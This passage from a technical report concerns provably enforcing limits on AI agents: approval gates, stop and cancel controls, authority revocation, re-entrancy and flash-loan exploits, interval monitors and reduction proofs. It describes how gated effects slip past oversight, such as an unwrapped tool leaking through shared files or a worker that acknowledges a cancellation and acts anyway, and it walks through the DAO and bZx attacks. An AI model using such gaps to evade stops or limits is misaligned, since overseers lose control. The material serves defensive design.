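- No service accepts an old order after its credit has gone to a new one.

This safety leaves some money unusable. A branch that has lost contact and spent its own share may have to refuse requests forever. Zhu and Wang also prove that groups that can't communicate can keep spending safely only if they spend from shares assigned in advance. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) applies this method to counters with copies in several places.

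They checked small cases of their protocol with a model checker and ran two processes that crashed at chosen points. The tests caught the timeout refund when someone deliberately restored it. The tests did not involve a live payment service, so they don't show whether a real bank can supply the required receipts.

### Human approval as a long gap

An approval request can wait for hours, far longer than a network delay. Agentic Redux avoids the problem by halting all other activity during a review, but in Fernandez's model other activity continues. If the gate escalates an action a in state s, it adds the pair (s, a) to a set of pending requests and changes nothing else. When a supervisor allows the request, the action takes effect in the current state sₜ, so the gate's reading of s is no longer relevant.

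Fernandez proves that escalation preserves the guarantee of an atomic gate if and only if the resolution is also atomic, meaning that evaluating Adm(sₜ, a) and applying T(sₜ, a) are a single step. The action then takes effect in the state that the supervisor's side evaluated. If the two are separate, the supervisor is another split gate, and by Fernandez's main theorem, there is a run in which something changes between the approval and the effect.

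Like the main theorem, the second half of this proof needs the added assumption that some outside change can make this particular approved action inadmissible.

A person can't read, think and click in one step, but software can recheck the written conditions when the person clicks and, if they hold, act in the same step. Suppose the spending limit is 10 credits and an agent asks for 1 credit at 9 a.m., when spending is 9. Another transfer brings spending to 10 at noon, and the supervisor approves the first request at 3 p.m. The software then blocks the request despite the approval, because 10 + 1 > 10.

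Reviewers judge some things that no written condition covers, such as whether a supplier seems trustworthy. Software can't recheck that judgment, but it can detect changes in the facts behind it. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) ties each permission to act to particular versions of the policy and the state, and a relevant change to either cancels the permission before the effect can commit. An approval system could likewise tie each approval to the facts it shows the reviewer, and ask the reviewer again if those facts change.

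The gate could also reserve the credit at nine. The approval at three then can't fail for lack of money, and in the meantime everyone else can use the rest of the budget. O'Neil lists this use of escrow, which allows human interaction in the middle of a transaction, among its advantages. If the reviewer never answers, a timeout can safely free the credit because no order has left the gate. Freeing it on a timeout after dispatch would be the mistake that Zhu and Wang describe.

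### What people expect a stop to do

People also expect to be able to stop an agent that is already running. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets out four conditions that they expect the controls of an agent framework to meet:

- **Pause:** while a run is waiting for approval, none of its gated effects happens.
- **Reject:** a rejected effect never happens.
- **Resume:** each intended effect happens at most once, even if the framework repeats some work.
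- **Cancel or time out:** once the caller has seen that the run has stopped, none of its effects lands.

Khan applies these conditions at the commit point, such as when a mail server accepts an email for delivery. Computation may continue during a pause as long as it has no gated effect. The conditions don't require that a decision ever arrive. Khan found that not all widely used frameworks met them.

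His repair is SoundGate, a gate that runs as a separate process outside the framework. Each effect arrives with the name of its run, an idempotency key and a flag that indicates whether it needs approval. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If the run has been cancelled or closed, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this key for this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse.
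4. If it needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

A short piece of code around each tool carries out the effect only after the gate releases it, and refuses if it can't reach the gate. Cancelling a run drops everything the gate was holding for it, so a late approval releases nothing. The key must stay the same when the framework repeats an action, or the gate can't recognize the repeat. If two different actions share a key, the gate refuses the second, which is inconvenient but safe.

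In this report's terms, SoundGate is a split gate, because it decides whether to release a payment and the tool then has to contact the bank. If someone cancels the run between those two steps, the payment can go through after the stop, even though the gate released nothing after the cancellation. Khan states that the gate can't roll back an effect already in flight, so it meets the fourth condition only for effects it has not yet released.

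Approval has two other limits. A pause holds only effects that carry the approval flag, and the run's other effects go ahead. Khan's conditions also don't cover the freshness of facts. SoundGate wouldn't check the budget before releasing the transfer that the supervisor approved at three, so it doesn't replace the atomic resolution that Fernandez requires.

### Complete mediation and the verified gate

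The guarantee covers only effects that pass through the gate, and Khan describes several ways to ensure that they do. The simplest is to wrap every tool by hand, but any tool that someone forgets to wrap acts without a check. A code scanner finds some of these omissions but misses calls that the code assembles while running and calls inside third-party libraries.

Khan built two versions in which the operating system blocks all network connections except the one to the gate, so a tool that someone forgot to wrap produces an error instead of an unchecked payment. Neither version covers effects that leave through shared files, shared memory or messages between programs on the same machine, so he added a profile that forbids the system calls these channels need. In his test, an unwrapped tool got out through all three channels without the profile and through none with it. Any unrestricted channel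 still depends on careful programming, and the operating system must still be trusted.

Khan checked the gate's decision logic in five ways:

| Method | What it covers | Result | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Verus, a verifier for Rust code | A model that handles one operation at a time | All 11 items proved | Overlapping operations; the match between model and code |
| Search with TLC, the model checker for the specification language TLA+ | Every order of operations for up to 4 runs with 3 keys each | 74,805,201 states, no violation | Larger numbers of runs and keys; the code |
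| Proof in TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+ | Any number of runs and keys | All 68 obligations proved | The code |
| Conformance testing | The real code against the model, over 12 million random operations | No difference | Sequences that the test didn't produce |
| Search with Loom, a tool for concurrent Rust code | The real code with two competing threads | 3 small tests, no failure | More threads and longer runs |

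The largest search is less varied than its size suggests, because its fourth run added no new kind of behaviour inside a run. It found 74,805,201 states, which is 93⁴, and the search with three runs found 804,357, which is 93³. Each run apparently has 93 possible states, and every combination occurs, which fits Khan's remark that runs share no state.

The unbounded proof removes the limit on size with an invariant of the kind used throughout this report. The invariant has three parts: the gate never records the same effect as both released and rejected, an effect on hold has no decision yet, and a closed run keeps no records of individual effects. The gate can safely discard its records of what it released because it refuses everything from a closed run before checking keys.

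Both results concern a model, and the conformance test connects that model to the code. The test ran the same operations on the model and the code, compared their answers and states after each one, and found no difference. Khan concludes that the chance of a difference is below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per operation, with 95% confidence. This treats the operations as independent, but they came in 200,000 sequences of about 60, and each operation in a sequence depends on the earlier ones. Counting sequences instead gives a weaker bound of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per sequence. Both bounds hold only for the mix of operations the test generated. For two runs with two keys each, Khan also tried every operation from all 729 states and again found no difference.

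The work found two errors. A randomized test, run before the formal checks began, showed that an agent could get a held effect released by resubmitting it without the approval flag, and that a later approval would release it a second time. Model checking then found that the gate could record a late rejection for an effect it had already released.

The proofs don't cover the compiler, the standard library, the network software or the disk. Khan argues that most faults there would cause a missing release, not a false one, but names two exceptions: a corrupted reply and a data structure that returns a wrong answer about its contents. The proofs also don't guarantee that any held effect will ever get a decision.

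### When withdrawn authority can no longer act

Stopping one run is easier than withdrawing a permission that an agent has already passed on. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a controller successfully cancels a task and revokes its access token, and the task's process exits. But the task had already placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside service, and a remote worker can still turn that reservation into an effect.

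To rule this out, they define *root-scoped quiescence*. A *root* is an original grant of authority, from which an agent may have derived tokens, subtasks and scheduled jobs. Withdrawing it starts with a *cut* in the central ledger, which stops anyone from issuing new authority under the grant. Each service that can carry out effects then installs its own fence and accepts nothing more under that grant. An effect can legitimately get through between the cut and the fence, but the service must account for it.

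Each service compares the effect with the fence in its own log, so the proof doesn't need synchronized clocks. Someone who wants to claim that a root is quiescent has to show four things:

1. Every service has installed its fence after the cut and has since accepted no effect under the old grant.
2. Every relevant effect that a service accepted before its fence has a receipt and can't give rise to another effect.
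3. Every task that depended on the old grant has ended, can produce no further effects, or has moved to authority that doesn't depend on it.
4. Every message sent under the old grant is accounted for.

The fourth item is easy to miss because one service can report that it has nothing to send just before it sends a message, and another can report an empty inbox just before that message arrives. Both reports are correct, but work is still in progress. Zhu and Wang therefore match messages by identity. Each message must have been accepted into a task on the list, refused by a fence, or expired under a deadline that the system enforces. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

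Their main theorem states that if a verifier issues a certificate of quiescence, these conditions hold. Because fences stay in place, no later run can add a new effect under the old grant. Effects accepted before a fence may still occur later. For example, a bank may accept a payment before its fence and settle it the next day. The certificate establishes that the list of such effects is complete and can't grow.

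The theorem assumes that the list of services and channels is complete and that each fence works as its service reports. If a service can neither list its open work nor install a fence, the correct answer is "indeterminate". Zhu and Wang prove that no observer can always do better from the remaining evidence. The verifier answers "not quiescent" if it finds a specific task or message still open. A timeout never changes either answer to "quiescent". Whether a certificate ever arrives depends on further assumptions, including that every service eventually responds.

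Withdrawing one grant should not stop work that another grant supports. If either grant A or grant B is enough for a shared worker, the worker can switch to B when A ends, provided that B is still valid, the remaining task stays the same, and the switch happens in one step. The switch is necessary because a task still running under A would keep the withdrawn authority. If the task needs both grants, it has to stop when A ends.

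In a local test, a worker had already scheduled an effect when the controller asked it to cancel. The worker acknowledged the cancellation and then attempted the effect anyway. The receiving program accepted the effect after a cancellation alone and after a cancellation with a cut, and only the fence stopped it. The effects were harmless records on one machine, so the test supports the protocol's logic but doesn't show that commercial services can provide the fences and receipts it needs.

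## What an agent can do inside a step or between two checks

A gate that accounts for every pending effect can still rely on a wrong model of what a single action contains. An action modeled as one step may return control to the agent partway through, or run a whole program of effects after a single check. In a physical system, effects also continue between checks.

### What others can see during a step

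Whether an operation counts as one step depends on who can observe it while it runs. *Investigating Atomicity and Observability* (Burton and Jones, 2005) compares a sequential version of a component, which handles one call at a time, with a concurrent version, which accepts a second call before the first has ended. A developer may treat the calls as single steps if no permitted *context*, the program that uses the component, can detect which version it is using.

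Suppose the component has one procedure for writing data and one for reading it. A program that calls "write", waits for the return and then calls "read" can't distinguish the sequential version from the concurrent one. But a program that calls "read" before "write" has returned gets stuck with the sequential version and continues with the concurrent one. Two programs that make one call each can detect the difference together if they can exchange messages during their calls, or afterwards if calls and returns carry timestamps.

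A claim that something is atomic therefore includes a restriction on the context. Burton and Jones observe that the usual definitions often leave it implicit. One restriction they consider "certainly necessary" is that no process may call an object while waiting for that object to return from an earlier call.

They deliberately ignore some differences. For example, a lookup table can return from an insertion immediately and finish the work in the background. Its answers are acceptable, but a user who timed the calls could tell it from a table that makes the caller wait. Their programming language has no timestamps, so programs written in it can't make this comparison. This difference doesn't matter for a spending limit, but it could matter if the time an operation takes reveals a secret.

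In an agent-agnostic proof, the agent is part of the context. An agent can't act during a step if it proposes an action and then waits, but it may be able to if it receives messages from a running tool.

### A call that returns to its caller

Ethereum is a blockchain that runs programs called *smart contracts*, which can hold money and call one another. It executes transactions one at a time, and if a transaction fails, it undoes all of that transaction's changes. Even so, a proof can't assume that a contract's code runs as one uninterrupted step. When a contract pays another contract, the recipient's code can run and call the first contract again before the payment has ended. This is called *re-entrancy*.

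The best-known case is the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. Grossman, Abraham and colleagues (2018), in *Online Detection of Effectively Callback Free Objects with Applications to Smart Contracts*, reduce its flaw to a small example. A fund records each client's credit and its own balance. A withdrawal works as follows:

1. Read the client's credit, and stop if it is zero.
2. Subtract the credit from the fund's balance.
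3. Pay the client, which runs the client's code.
4. Set the client's credit to zero.

The invariant is that all credits add up to the balance. If a withdrawal is one step, it reduces the total credits and the balance by the same amount, and a deposit increases both by the same amount. By induction, the invariant holds for every sequence of deposits and withdrawals by any clients.

Suppose the fund holds 200, with 100 belonging to an attacker and 100 to an honest client. The attacker withdraws, and after line 2 the balance is 100 while the credits still add up to 200. In line 3, the attacker's code receives 100 and requests another withdrawal. The second call reads a credit of 100, because the first hasn't reached line 4. It reduces the balance to zero and pays out another 100. Both calls then finish and set the attacker's credit to zero. The honest client still has a credit of 100, but the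 fund is empty.

No other transaction was running, so the attacker didn't have to win a race. The transaction was atomic in the sense that either all of it happened or none of it did. Burton and Jones use "atomic" to mean isolation, which was missing here. The proof covers every sequence of calls, but not a call inside another call.

In June 2016, an attacker used this flaw to withdraw money from the DAO many times in one transaction (Buterin, 2016, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*). Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, put the loss at more than $60 million, about a third of the fund's value. Recovering the money required a controversial change to the blockchain's agreed history, and some users kept the original chain running as a separate network.

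The flaw is easy to miss because the line that hands over control looks like an ordinary payment, as in an example BokkyPooBah posted on Ethereum Stack Exchange. Setting the credit to zero before paying fixes the flaw, because no credit is left for a second call, which then stops. A budget gate does the same when it reserves money before sending an order.

A gate that pays first and updates its total afterwards has the same weakness as the DAO. If the payment tool notifies the agent before it returns, the agent can request another payment, and the gate may check that request against the old total. A lock that keeps out other threads might not help, because many locks let the thread that already holds them acquire them again.

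### When callbacks do no harm

A platform could forbid all such calls, but correct contracts use them too. Grossman and colleagues therefore define a weaker condition, *effectively callback free*, which allows a contract to be called back as long as this makes no difference to its final state.

A *callback* to an object o occurs when o calls another object and something calls o again before that call ends. A *complete execution* starts and ends with no call in progress. It is effectively callback free for o if there is a series of complete executions that contains no callbacks to o and meets three conditions:

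- o has the same code as in the original execution.
- o starts in the same state.
- o ends in the same state.

The other objects may have different code in the substitute series. The object is effectively callback free if every complete execution meets this definition, whatever code the other objects run.

The attack on the fund doesn't meet this condition, because it ends with a balance of 0 and credits of 100. Without callbacks, every deposit and withdrawal preserves the invariant, so no series of them can end in that state. In the repaired contract, the second withdrawal does nothing, so moving it after the first gives the same final state.

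The one-step proof is valid again for such objects. Grossman and colleagues consider an object whose state only its own code can change. They replace each call it makes to other objects with an arbitrary return value, and let an imaginary client call it in any order with any arguments. If the original object is effectively callback free, every state it can have between calls also occurs in this simpler system. An author can therefore treat each call as one step without looking at any other contract, including those not yet written.

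Dafny, a program verifier, couldn't verify either version of the fund without the assumption of callback freedom. With the assumption, it proved the invariant. The theorem also applies if the platform cancels every execution that isn't effectively callback free, so even the flawed fund would be safe on such a platform.

The condition concerns only the object's state between calls, so it doesn't protect someone who reads the state during a call. Suppose the attacker asks a lender to inspect the fund during line 3 instead of withdrawing twice. The lender sees credits of 200 and a balance of 100, figures that never occur together between calls. The fund still ends in the right state, so the execution is effectively callback free, even if the lender makes a bad loan.

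A stricter version of the condition rules this out by allowing the substitute series only to reorder the object's own operations. Two operations *conflict* if they use the same field and at least one of them writes to it, and conflicting operations must keep their order. The lender's inspection would have to come after the withdrawal because it read the new balance, but also before the withdrawal because it read the old credit. The double withdrawal fails the stricter condition in the same way.

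No algorithm can always decide whether an execution meets the basic condition, but a program can check the stricter version in polynomial time. Grossman and colleagues built this check into an Ethereum client and replayed about 96 million executions, covering the blockchain's history up to June 2017. The check flagged 3,321 executions, of which 3,296 were in the DAO contract. It added 3.4% to the running time in their benchmark.

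They count only 10 of the flagged executions as legitimate. This is a tiny share of all executions, so blocking them would have disrupted little. But it is a large share of the 25 executions that the check flagged outside the DAO contract. The check catches the DAO attack and rarely blocks legitimate executions, but the data contain few other attacks to test it on.

### One permitted action with many effects

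An agent may ask to run a script that makes fifty payments. If the gate treats running the script as one action, it checks only once for all fifty payments. A cap on each action is then useless, because the agent decides how much to put into an action.

*Flash loans* show how much an agent can do inside a single step. A flash loan is a loan that the borrower takes out and repays within one blockchain transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction, including the loan. The lender therefore bears no risk of default and needs no collateral, as *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains. Anyone can borrow everything in the lending pool, and the largest pool held more than $1 billion in September 2020.

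Traders use such loans to profit from price differences between exchanges. In one case, a trader borrowed about $2 million, exchanged it twice, repaid the loan and kept about $16,000. But on 18 February 2020, an attacker used a flash loan against a lending platform called bZx, all within one transaction:

1. The attacker borrowed 7,500 ether.
2. The attacker spent 4,418 ether on sUSD, a token intended to track the dollar. On two of the markets, these purchases drove the rate from about 268 sUSD per ether to about 108.
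3. The attacker gave bZx the sUSD as collateral. bZx took its price from those two markets, so it valued the tokens at about two and a half times their price elsewhere and lent 6,799 ether.
4. The attacker repaid the 7,500 ether and kept 2,381, worth about $635,000.

The transaction fee was $119. At the undistorted rate, the collateral was worth only about 4,100 ether, but bZx's check passed, and so did the check that the flash loan had been repaid. bZx read the live price and made the loan with nobody else able to act in between, but the attacker had just created that price.

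Atomicity protected the attacker because nobody could trade the price back to normal between the purchase and the second loan, and the blockchain would have undone the trades if anything had gone wrong. With separate transactions, the attacker would have needed thousands of ether or enough collateral to borrow them, and would have risked losing money if other traders reacted.

Making a step larger can therefore increase what an agent can do. A flash loan breaks the rule "every loan has collateral" while it is outstanding, but the rule holds again by the end of the step. If the gate checks only the final state, the agent can pass through forbidden states and reach results that no sequence of separately checked actions could produce. A large step is safer if the gate determines its contents, such as one check and one payment. If the agent writes the contents, the step also protects whatever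 the agent does inside it.

Attacks related to flash loans have grown larger. *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) lists attacks that cost the platforms PancakeBunny $200 million and Beanstalk Farms $182 million. But flash loans also have many ordinary uses, which a ban would block. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reports that platforms like Aave processed $12.3 billion in flash loans in 2023.

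One defence is to check the rule inside the bundle as well as at the end. Three days before the sUSD attack, another attacker had used a flash loan to make bZx buy a bitcoin-backed token at about three times the market price. The resulting position was immediately worth less than its debt. Qin and colleagues note that a check at that point could have cancelled the whole transaction. bZx's contracts contained such a check but didn't invoke it properly.

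Another defence is to base the check on facts that the bundle can't change. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) describes how an attacker could borrow voting tokens, use them to take control of a platform, and return them in the same transaction. A vote that counts current holdings would accept the borrowed tokens. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* proposes time-weighted snapshots instead, which should give almost no weight to tokens held for a single transaction. The agent may have just arranged the latest state, whereas "held these tokens last week" is a stable condition. Snapshots are therefore safer here, even though they seem to conflict with the usual advice to check the latest state.

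A third approach is to break up the bundle. *Protecting DeFi Platforms against Non-Price Flash Loan Attacks* (2025) presents FlashGuard, which looks for suspicious transactions while they are waiting for execution and tries to disrupt them. It detected all 20 past attacks in its test and wrongly flagged 0.074% of the transactions examined, not counting some trading bots it also flagged. An attacker who could keep a transaction out of the public queue would probably escape it.

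The simplest solution is usually to gate each effect in an agent's script separately, so a script that makes fifty payments needs fifty checks. If the gate has to approve the script as a whole, it should apply the rule to every intermediate state that matters. As with pending refunds, money the script will receive later can't cover a payment it makes now.

### Checks at intervals

A gate can check every payment, but it can't check a car's position at every instant. The car keeps moving between checks, so the proof has to cover that motion too.

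The computer scientist André Platzer developed *differential dynamic logic* for systems that combine program steps with continuous motion. A typical safety claim has the form

init → [{ctrl; plant}\*] safe.

The safety claim is that if the system starts in a state satisfying "init", every state it can reach by repeating "ctrl" and then "plant" is safe. Here "ctrl" is the controller's decision and "plant" is the motion that follows, described by differential equations. The motion may stop at any moment the model allows, so the claim also covers the moments between decisions.

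Consider a car at distance d from a wall, driving towards it at speed v. The controller can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate b:

- ctrl: (?P; a := A) ∪ (a := −b)
- plant: d′ = −v, v′ = a, as long as v ≥ 0

The symbol ∪ means that the controller may choose either option, and ?P means that it may accelerate only if condition P is true. The model doesn't specify how the controller chooses, so the proof holds for any method of choosing.

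A modeler can represent the timing of checks in two ways. In an *event-triggered* model, the controller acts at the moment an important event happens, such as the car reaching the last point at which it can still stop. This simplifies the proof, but a real controller would have to monitor the distance continuously. In a *time-triggered* model, the controller acts at least once every ε seconds. The modeler adds a clock t, resets it to zero at each decision, and lets the motion continue only while t ≤ ε. The event-triggered model gives finer control but requires a stronger assumption, because it leaves no gap in which the car could pass that last point unnoticed.

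With continuous checking, the car can go on accelerating until d = v²/(2b), which is its braking distance. With checks every ε seconds, P has to allow for a full interval of acceleration followed by braking:

1. During the interval, the car travels εv + Aε²/2.
2. Its speed rises to v + Aε.
3. It then needs (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop.

Expanding the square in the third line gives v²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv). Adding the distance from the first line gives condition P:

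d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

The invariant is d ≥ v²/(2b), so the car can still stop in time. Braking preserves it because d and the braking distance shrink at the same rate. Acceleration preserves it because P allows for the full interval, and stopping after a shorter interval takes less room. The controller can therefore still brake safely at every check.

For a car driving at 10 m/s with b = 5 m/s² and A = 2 m/s², the condition requires 10 metres with continuous checking, about 11.4 metres with a check every 0.1 seconds, and 25.4 metres with a check every second. If a developer uses the 10-metre condition from the event-triggered proof in a car that checks every 0.1 seconds, the car may accelerate when it is exactly 10 metres from the wall. If it does, by the next check it has 8.99 metres left but needs 10.4 to stop, so it hits the wall at almost 4 m/s. If it checks only once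 a second, it hits the wall before the next check.

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how Nathan Fulton and Platzer used such proofs in 2018 to guard controllers that learn by trial and error. Each action has a condition like P, and a *controller monitor* allows only actions whose conditions hold. The learning program can choose any allowed action, so the proof holds even at the start of training, when its choices may be poor.

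The guard always needs a safe action to fall back on. A payment gate can refuse, and no money moves, but a car keeps moving when the guard refuses to let it accelerate, so the proof has to show that braking is still safe at every check. Less frequent checks leave the controller less freedom. At 20 metres, the car in the example may accelerate if it checks every 0.1 seconds, but not if it checks once a second.

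Fulton and Platzer add a *model monitor*, which compares what the real system does with what the model allows. If a wet road reduces braking from 5 to 3 m/s², the car's speed soon differs from the prediction, and the monitor can detect that the proof no longer applies. But detecting this can't always restore safety. The car now needs 16.7 metres to stop from 10 m/s, so if it began braking 11.4 metres from the wall, it will still hit the wall.

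The formula assumes that the controller's readings are current and its commands take effect immediately. If a command takes effect δ seconds after the reading it is based on, the car may accelerate for ε + δ seconds before it brakes, so P must use ε + δ instead of ε. With a check every 0.1 seconds and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car in the example needs about 14.3 metres instead of 11.4.

A monitor that reads an agent's spending at intervals needs a similar margin. Suppose it checks every ε minutes, the agent can spend at most r credits per minute, and up to q credits of payments may still go through after a stop. With a limit of 10 credits, the monitor may let the agent continue only if

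spent + rε + q ≤ 10.

Here q corresponds to the braking distance. If r is 2, q is 1 and the monitor checks once a minute, it has to stop the agent as soon as it finds that spending has passed 7 credits. Physics limits how fast a car can accelerate, but a software agent may be able to empty an account in less than a second. No margin is large enough unless something enforces r, and that requires a check on every payment.

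## How to prove that a large step can stand for many small ones

In a running program, the gate checks a payment in several small steps: it takes a lock, reads the total, compares it with the limit, adds the amount and releases the lock. A proof that treats these steps separately has to cover every way they can interleave with the steps of other processes. *Reduction* avoids most of that work by proving once that the small steps have the same outcome as one large step. The rest of the proof then deals only with the large step.

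### Right movers and left movers

Richard Lipton published the basic theorem in 1975, and Lamport and Schneider restate it in terms of the order of neighbouring actions. Suppose that in some run Alice's transfer performs an action ρ, and another process then performs an action α. If the opposite order would have led to the same state, we can rewrite the run with α first. The action ρ *right-commutes* with α if this always works:

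whenever ρ followed by α leads from state s to state u, α followed by ρ also leads from s to u.

A *right mover* is an action that right-commutes with every action of every other process, so we can always move it later in a run. A *left mover* is an action we can always move earlier. The state here includes each process's position in its program and any decision it has recorded.

Taking a lock is a right mover. Once Alice has the lock, nobody else can take or release it, so if another process acts next, its action doesn't involve the lock and could have come first with the same result. Taking a lock isn't a left mover, because if Bob releases the lock and Alice then takes it, she couldn't have taken it before he released it. Releasing a lock is a left mover but not a right mover, for the same reasons in reverse.

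Lipton's theorem lets us treat a sequence of steps in one process as a single step if one step in the sequence has only right movers before it and only left movers after it. That one step doesn't have to commute with anything. Lipton also required that the sequence, once begun, can always finish by its own steps. Lamport and Schneider show that this requirement is needed to prove the absence of deadlock, but not to prove claims about the results of a program that finishes.

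### The budget check with a lock and without one

With a lock, Alice's transfer has this pattern:

| Step | Right mover? | Left mover? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lock | Yes | No |
| Read the total and decide | Yes | Yes |
| Add the amount, if allowed | Yes | Yes |
| Release the lock | No | Yes |

Let x, y and z be steps of other processes, such as sending an email. We can turn the run

take, x, read, y, add, z, release

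into

x, y, take, read, add, release, z

by moving "take" and "read" to the right and "release" to the left. Both runs end in the same state, but nothing interrupts the transfer in the second. The one-step budget proof covers the second run, and therefore the outcome of the first.

The two middle steps move in both directions only because nobody else can touch the total while Alice holds the lock, and that fact needs its own proof. In some conceivable states, Alice and Bob are both past the point of taking the lock, and their steps don't commute. Lamport and Schneider had the same problem with a shared buffer whose counters return to zero after reaching a maximum. Two of its steps failed to commute, but only in a state that no run could reach. They first prove an invariant, then test commutation only in states that satisfy it. For the budget, the invariant is that only the process holding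 the lock is between taking and releasing it. The argument also depends on complete mediation, since a maintenance script that changes the total without the lock would stop both middle steps from being movers.

Without the lock, only the check and the effect remain. To merge them, we need the check to be a right mover or the effect to be a left mover. If the total starts at 9, Alice's check passes, and Bob's effect then raises the total to 10. In the opposite order, Alice's check reads 10 and rejects her transfer. So her check isn't a right mover, and his effect isn't a left mover.

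All other pairs commute. Two checks don't change anything they share, and two additions give the same total in either order. The order of a check and another transfer's effect matters only when the total is 9, so a test that starts with plenty of money in the budget won't find the problem.

### What the merged step leaves out

A merged program has no states inside the merged operation, so a proof about it doesn't automatically cover those states. Lamport and Schneider illustrate this with a program that has only one process:

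y := x + 1; x := y

Both steps are movers because they have nothing to conflict with. Suppose x and y are equal at the start. They are equal in every state if the two assignments form one step, but if the assignments are separate steps, y is one larger than x in the state between them. So two atomic actions in a row are not the same as one atomic action, even when nothing else is running.

Lamport and Schneider's own theorem handles this. It concerns an operation made up of right movers R, a middle step A and left movers L, and a run that begins outside the operation. A condition Q holds in every state of the detailed program exactly when it holds in every state of the merged one, provided that:

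- R never makes Q false while the operation is in progress.
- L never repairs Q, meaning that if Q is false during the operation, it is still false when L has finished.
- Whenever Q is false and only L remains, L is able to finish.

A violation during the operation then always leads to a violation that also occurs in the merged program. In the example, the first assignment makes "x = y" false and the second restores it, so one of the conditions fails whichever assignment we choose as the middle step. A flash loan has the same structure, because borrowing breaks the collateral rule and repayment restores it. If these extra conditions fail, a weaker result by Doeppner still shows that Q holds whenever no process is inside the operation.

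The theorem covers only safety properties. Suppose one agent takes and releases a lock over and over. If we merge taking and releasing into one step, the lock is free in every state, so a second agent can always take it. In the real program, the second agent may find the lock taken every time it tries. Lamport and Schneider never finished revising their report for a journal because Lamport meanwhile found a stronger theorem, which he published later.

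### Making a step less exact so that it commutes

Some steps fail to commute only because the model describes them too precisely. *A Calculus of Atomic Actions* (Elmas, Qadeer and Tasiran, 2009) addresses this with a method that alternates two kinds of rewriting. Abstraction replaces an action with one that allows more outcomes, and reduction merges neighbouring actions. Neither removes a way for the program to violate its assertions, so if the final program can't violate them, the original can't either.

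One of their examples adds 1 to a shared variable x without a lock. The program copies x into a private variable t. It then uses *compare-and-swap*, an instruction that tests whether x still equals t and, if so, stores t + 1, all in one step. If x has changed, the program tries again. Reading x isn't a mover, because another process may change x. Elmas and colleagues get around this in four moves:

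1. They separate the successful attempt from the failed ones before it.
2. They replace each reading of x with "give t any value". This is safe because compare-and-swap rejects a wrong value.
3. They replace each failed compare-and-swap with a step that does nothing.
4. Everything before the successful compare-and-swap now involves only t, so it moves right, and the whole procedure becomes the single step x := x + 1.

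The same proof works for a gate that copies the total into t, tests whether t + 1 ≤ 10, and uses compare-and-swap to store the new total. After the second move, the gate may refuse a transfer because t is wrong, but a refusal can't break the limit.

This trick also connects the reservation ledger for slow payments with the original budget proof. That ledger allows a reservation of k if spent + reserved + k ≤ 10, and later settles the actual cost c, which is at most k. Settling never raises spent + reserved, so a transfer that made a reservation just before another transfer settled could also have made it just after. But changing the order can change a refusal. If the gate refuses Bob just before Alice's charge settles for less than she reserved, settling her charge first might have left enough room for him.

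We can solve this by weakening the model so that the gate may refuse any request at any time. Settling then commutes with refusals too, becomes a left mover, and merges with the reservation. In the merged program, nothing stays reserved between steps, so the transfer becomes

spent + k ≤ 10 → spent := spent + c.

This is the action from the one-step proof, except that the cost may be lower than the amount checked. It now covers payments that take days, but we can no longer prove that the gate allows every transfer there is room for. The merger also fails if another process reads *spent* by itself, because a settlement changes that number.

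Elmas and colleagues make a similar exchange when they verify a cache for a storage device. They let the model return fewer bytes than the cache has available, which turns a step that didn't commute into a right mover. Their tool, QED, checks each rewrite automatically, but a person has to suggest which to try.

### Linearizable operations

Reduction requires the program's text. Often the author of a proof has only a component with documented operations, such as a ledger that many agents share. The usual requirement for such a component is *linearizability*, which Herlihy and Wing introduced in 1990. Golab, Higham and Woelfel (2011), in *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation*, call it the "gold standard" among algorithm designers. Informally, each operation appears to take effect at one moment between its call and its return. More exactly, a run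 is linearizable if we can arrange its operations in a single line such that:

1. The line contains every completed operation, and possibly some unfinished ones, with the results that the completed operations returned.
2. These results are correct for a component that handles one operation at a time.
3. If one operation returned before another was called, it comes earlier in the line.

Peng and Wu's policy-state serializability applies the same idea to a gate's decisions.

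Two linearizable operations in a row are not one linearizable operation. Suppose a ledger offers "read" and "add", both linearizable. Alice's agent reads 9 and then adds 1. Each operation takes effect at its own moment, and Bob's addition can take effect between them. All six orders of two checks and two effects can occur with this ledger, including the four that overspend. Linearizability is *local*, meaning that a system built from linearizable components is itself linearizable, but this also covers only individual operations. To enforce the limit, the ledger has to offer "add if the total stays within the limit" as one operation.

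### What a scheduler can do with a coin flip

Suppose a proof assumes that a component's operations are single steps, and a developer then installs a linearizable version. Every run looks the same to the program using the component as some run with the single-step version. Any property that we can check one run at a time therefore still holds, including every safety property.

A hyperproperty, which is a property of the whole set of runs, may no longer hold when a linearizable version replaces the atomic one. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) uses response times as an example. "The average response time in this run is below a limit" is a property of one run, while "the average over all runs is below a limit" is a hyperproperty. Probability bounds and secrecy are also hyperproperties. The linearizable version allows no new kinds of run, but it may let a *scheduler*,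 which decides whose step comes next, choose among them in a new way.

Golab and colleagues demonstrate this with a shared variable R that starts at 1. One process writes 2 to R, flips a fair coin to pick 0 or 2, and writes the result to R. Another process reads R once, at a time the scheduler chooses to make the average value read as low as possible. If reads and writes are single steps, that average can't go below 1. A read at the beginning returns 1, a read between the two writes returns 2, and a read at the end returns 0 or 2 with equal probability. Basing the schedule on the coin's result doesn't lower the average, because the first write has already replaced the 1 with 2 before the coin is flipped.

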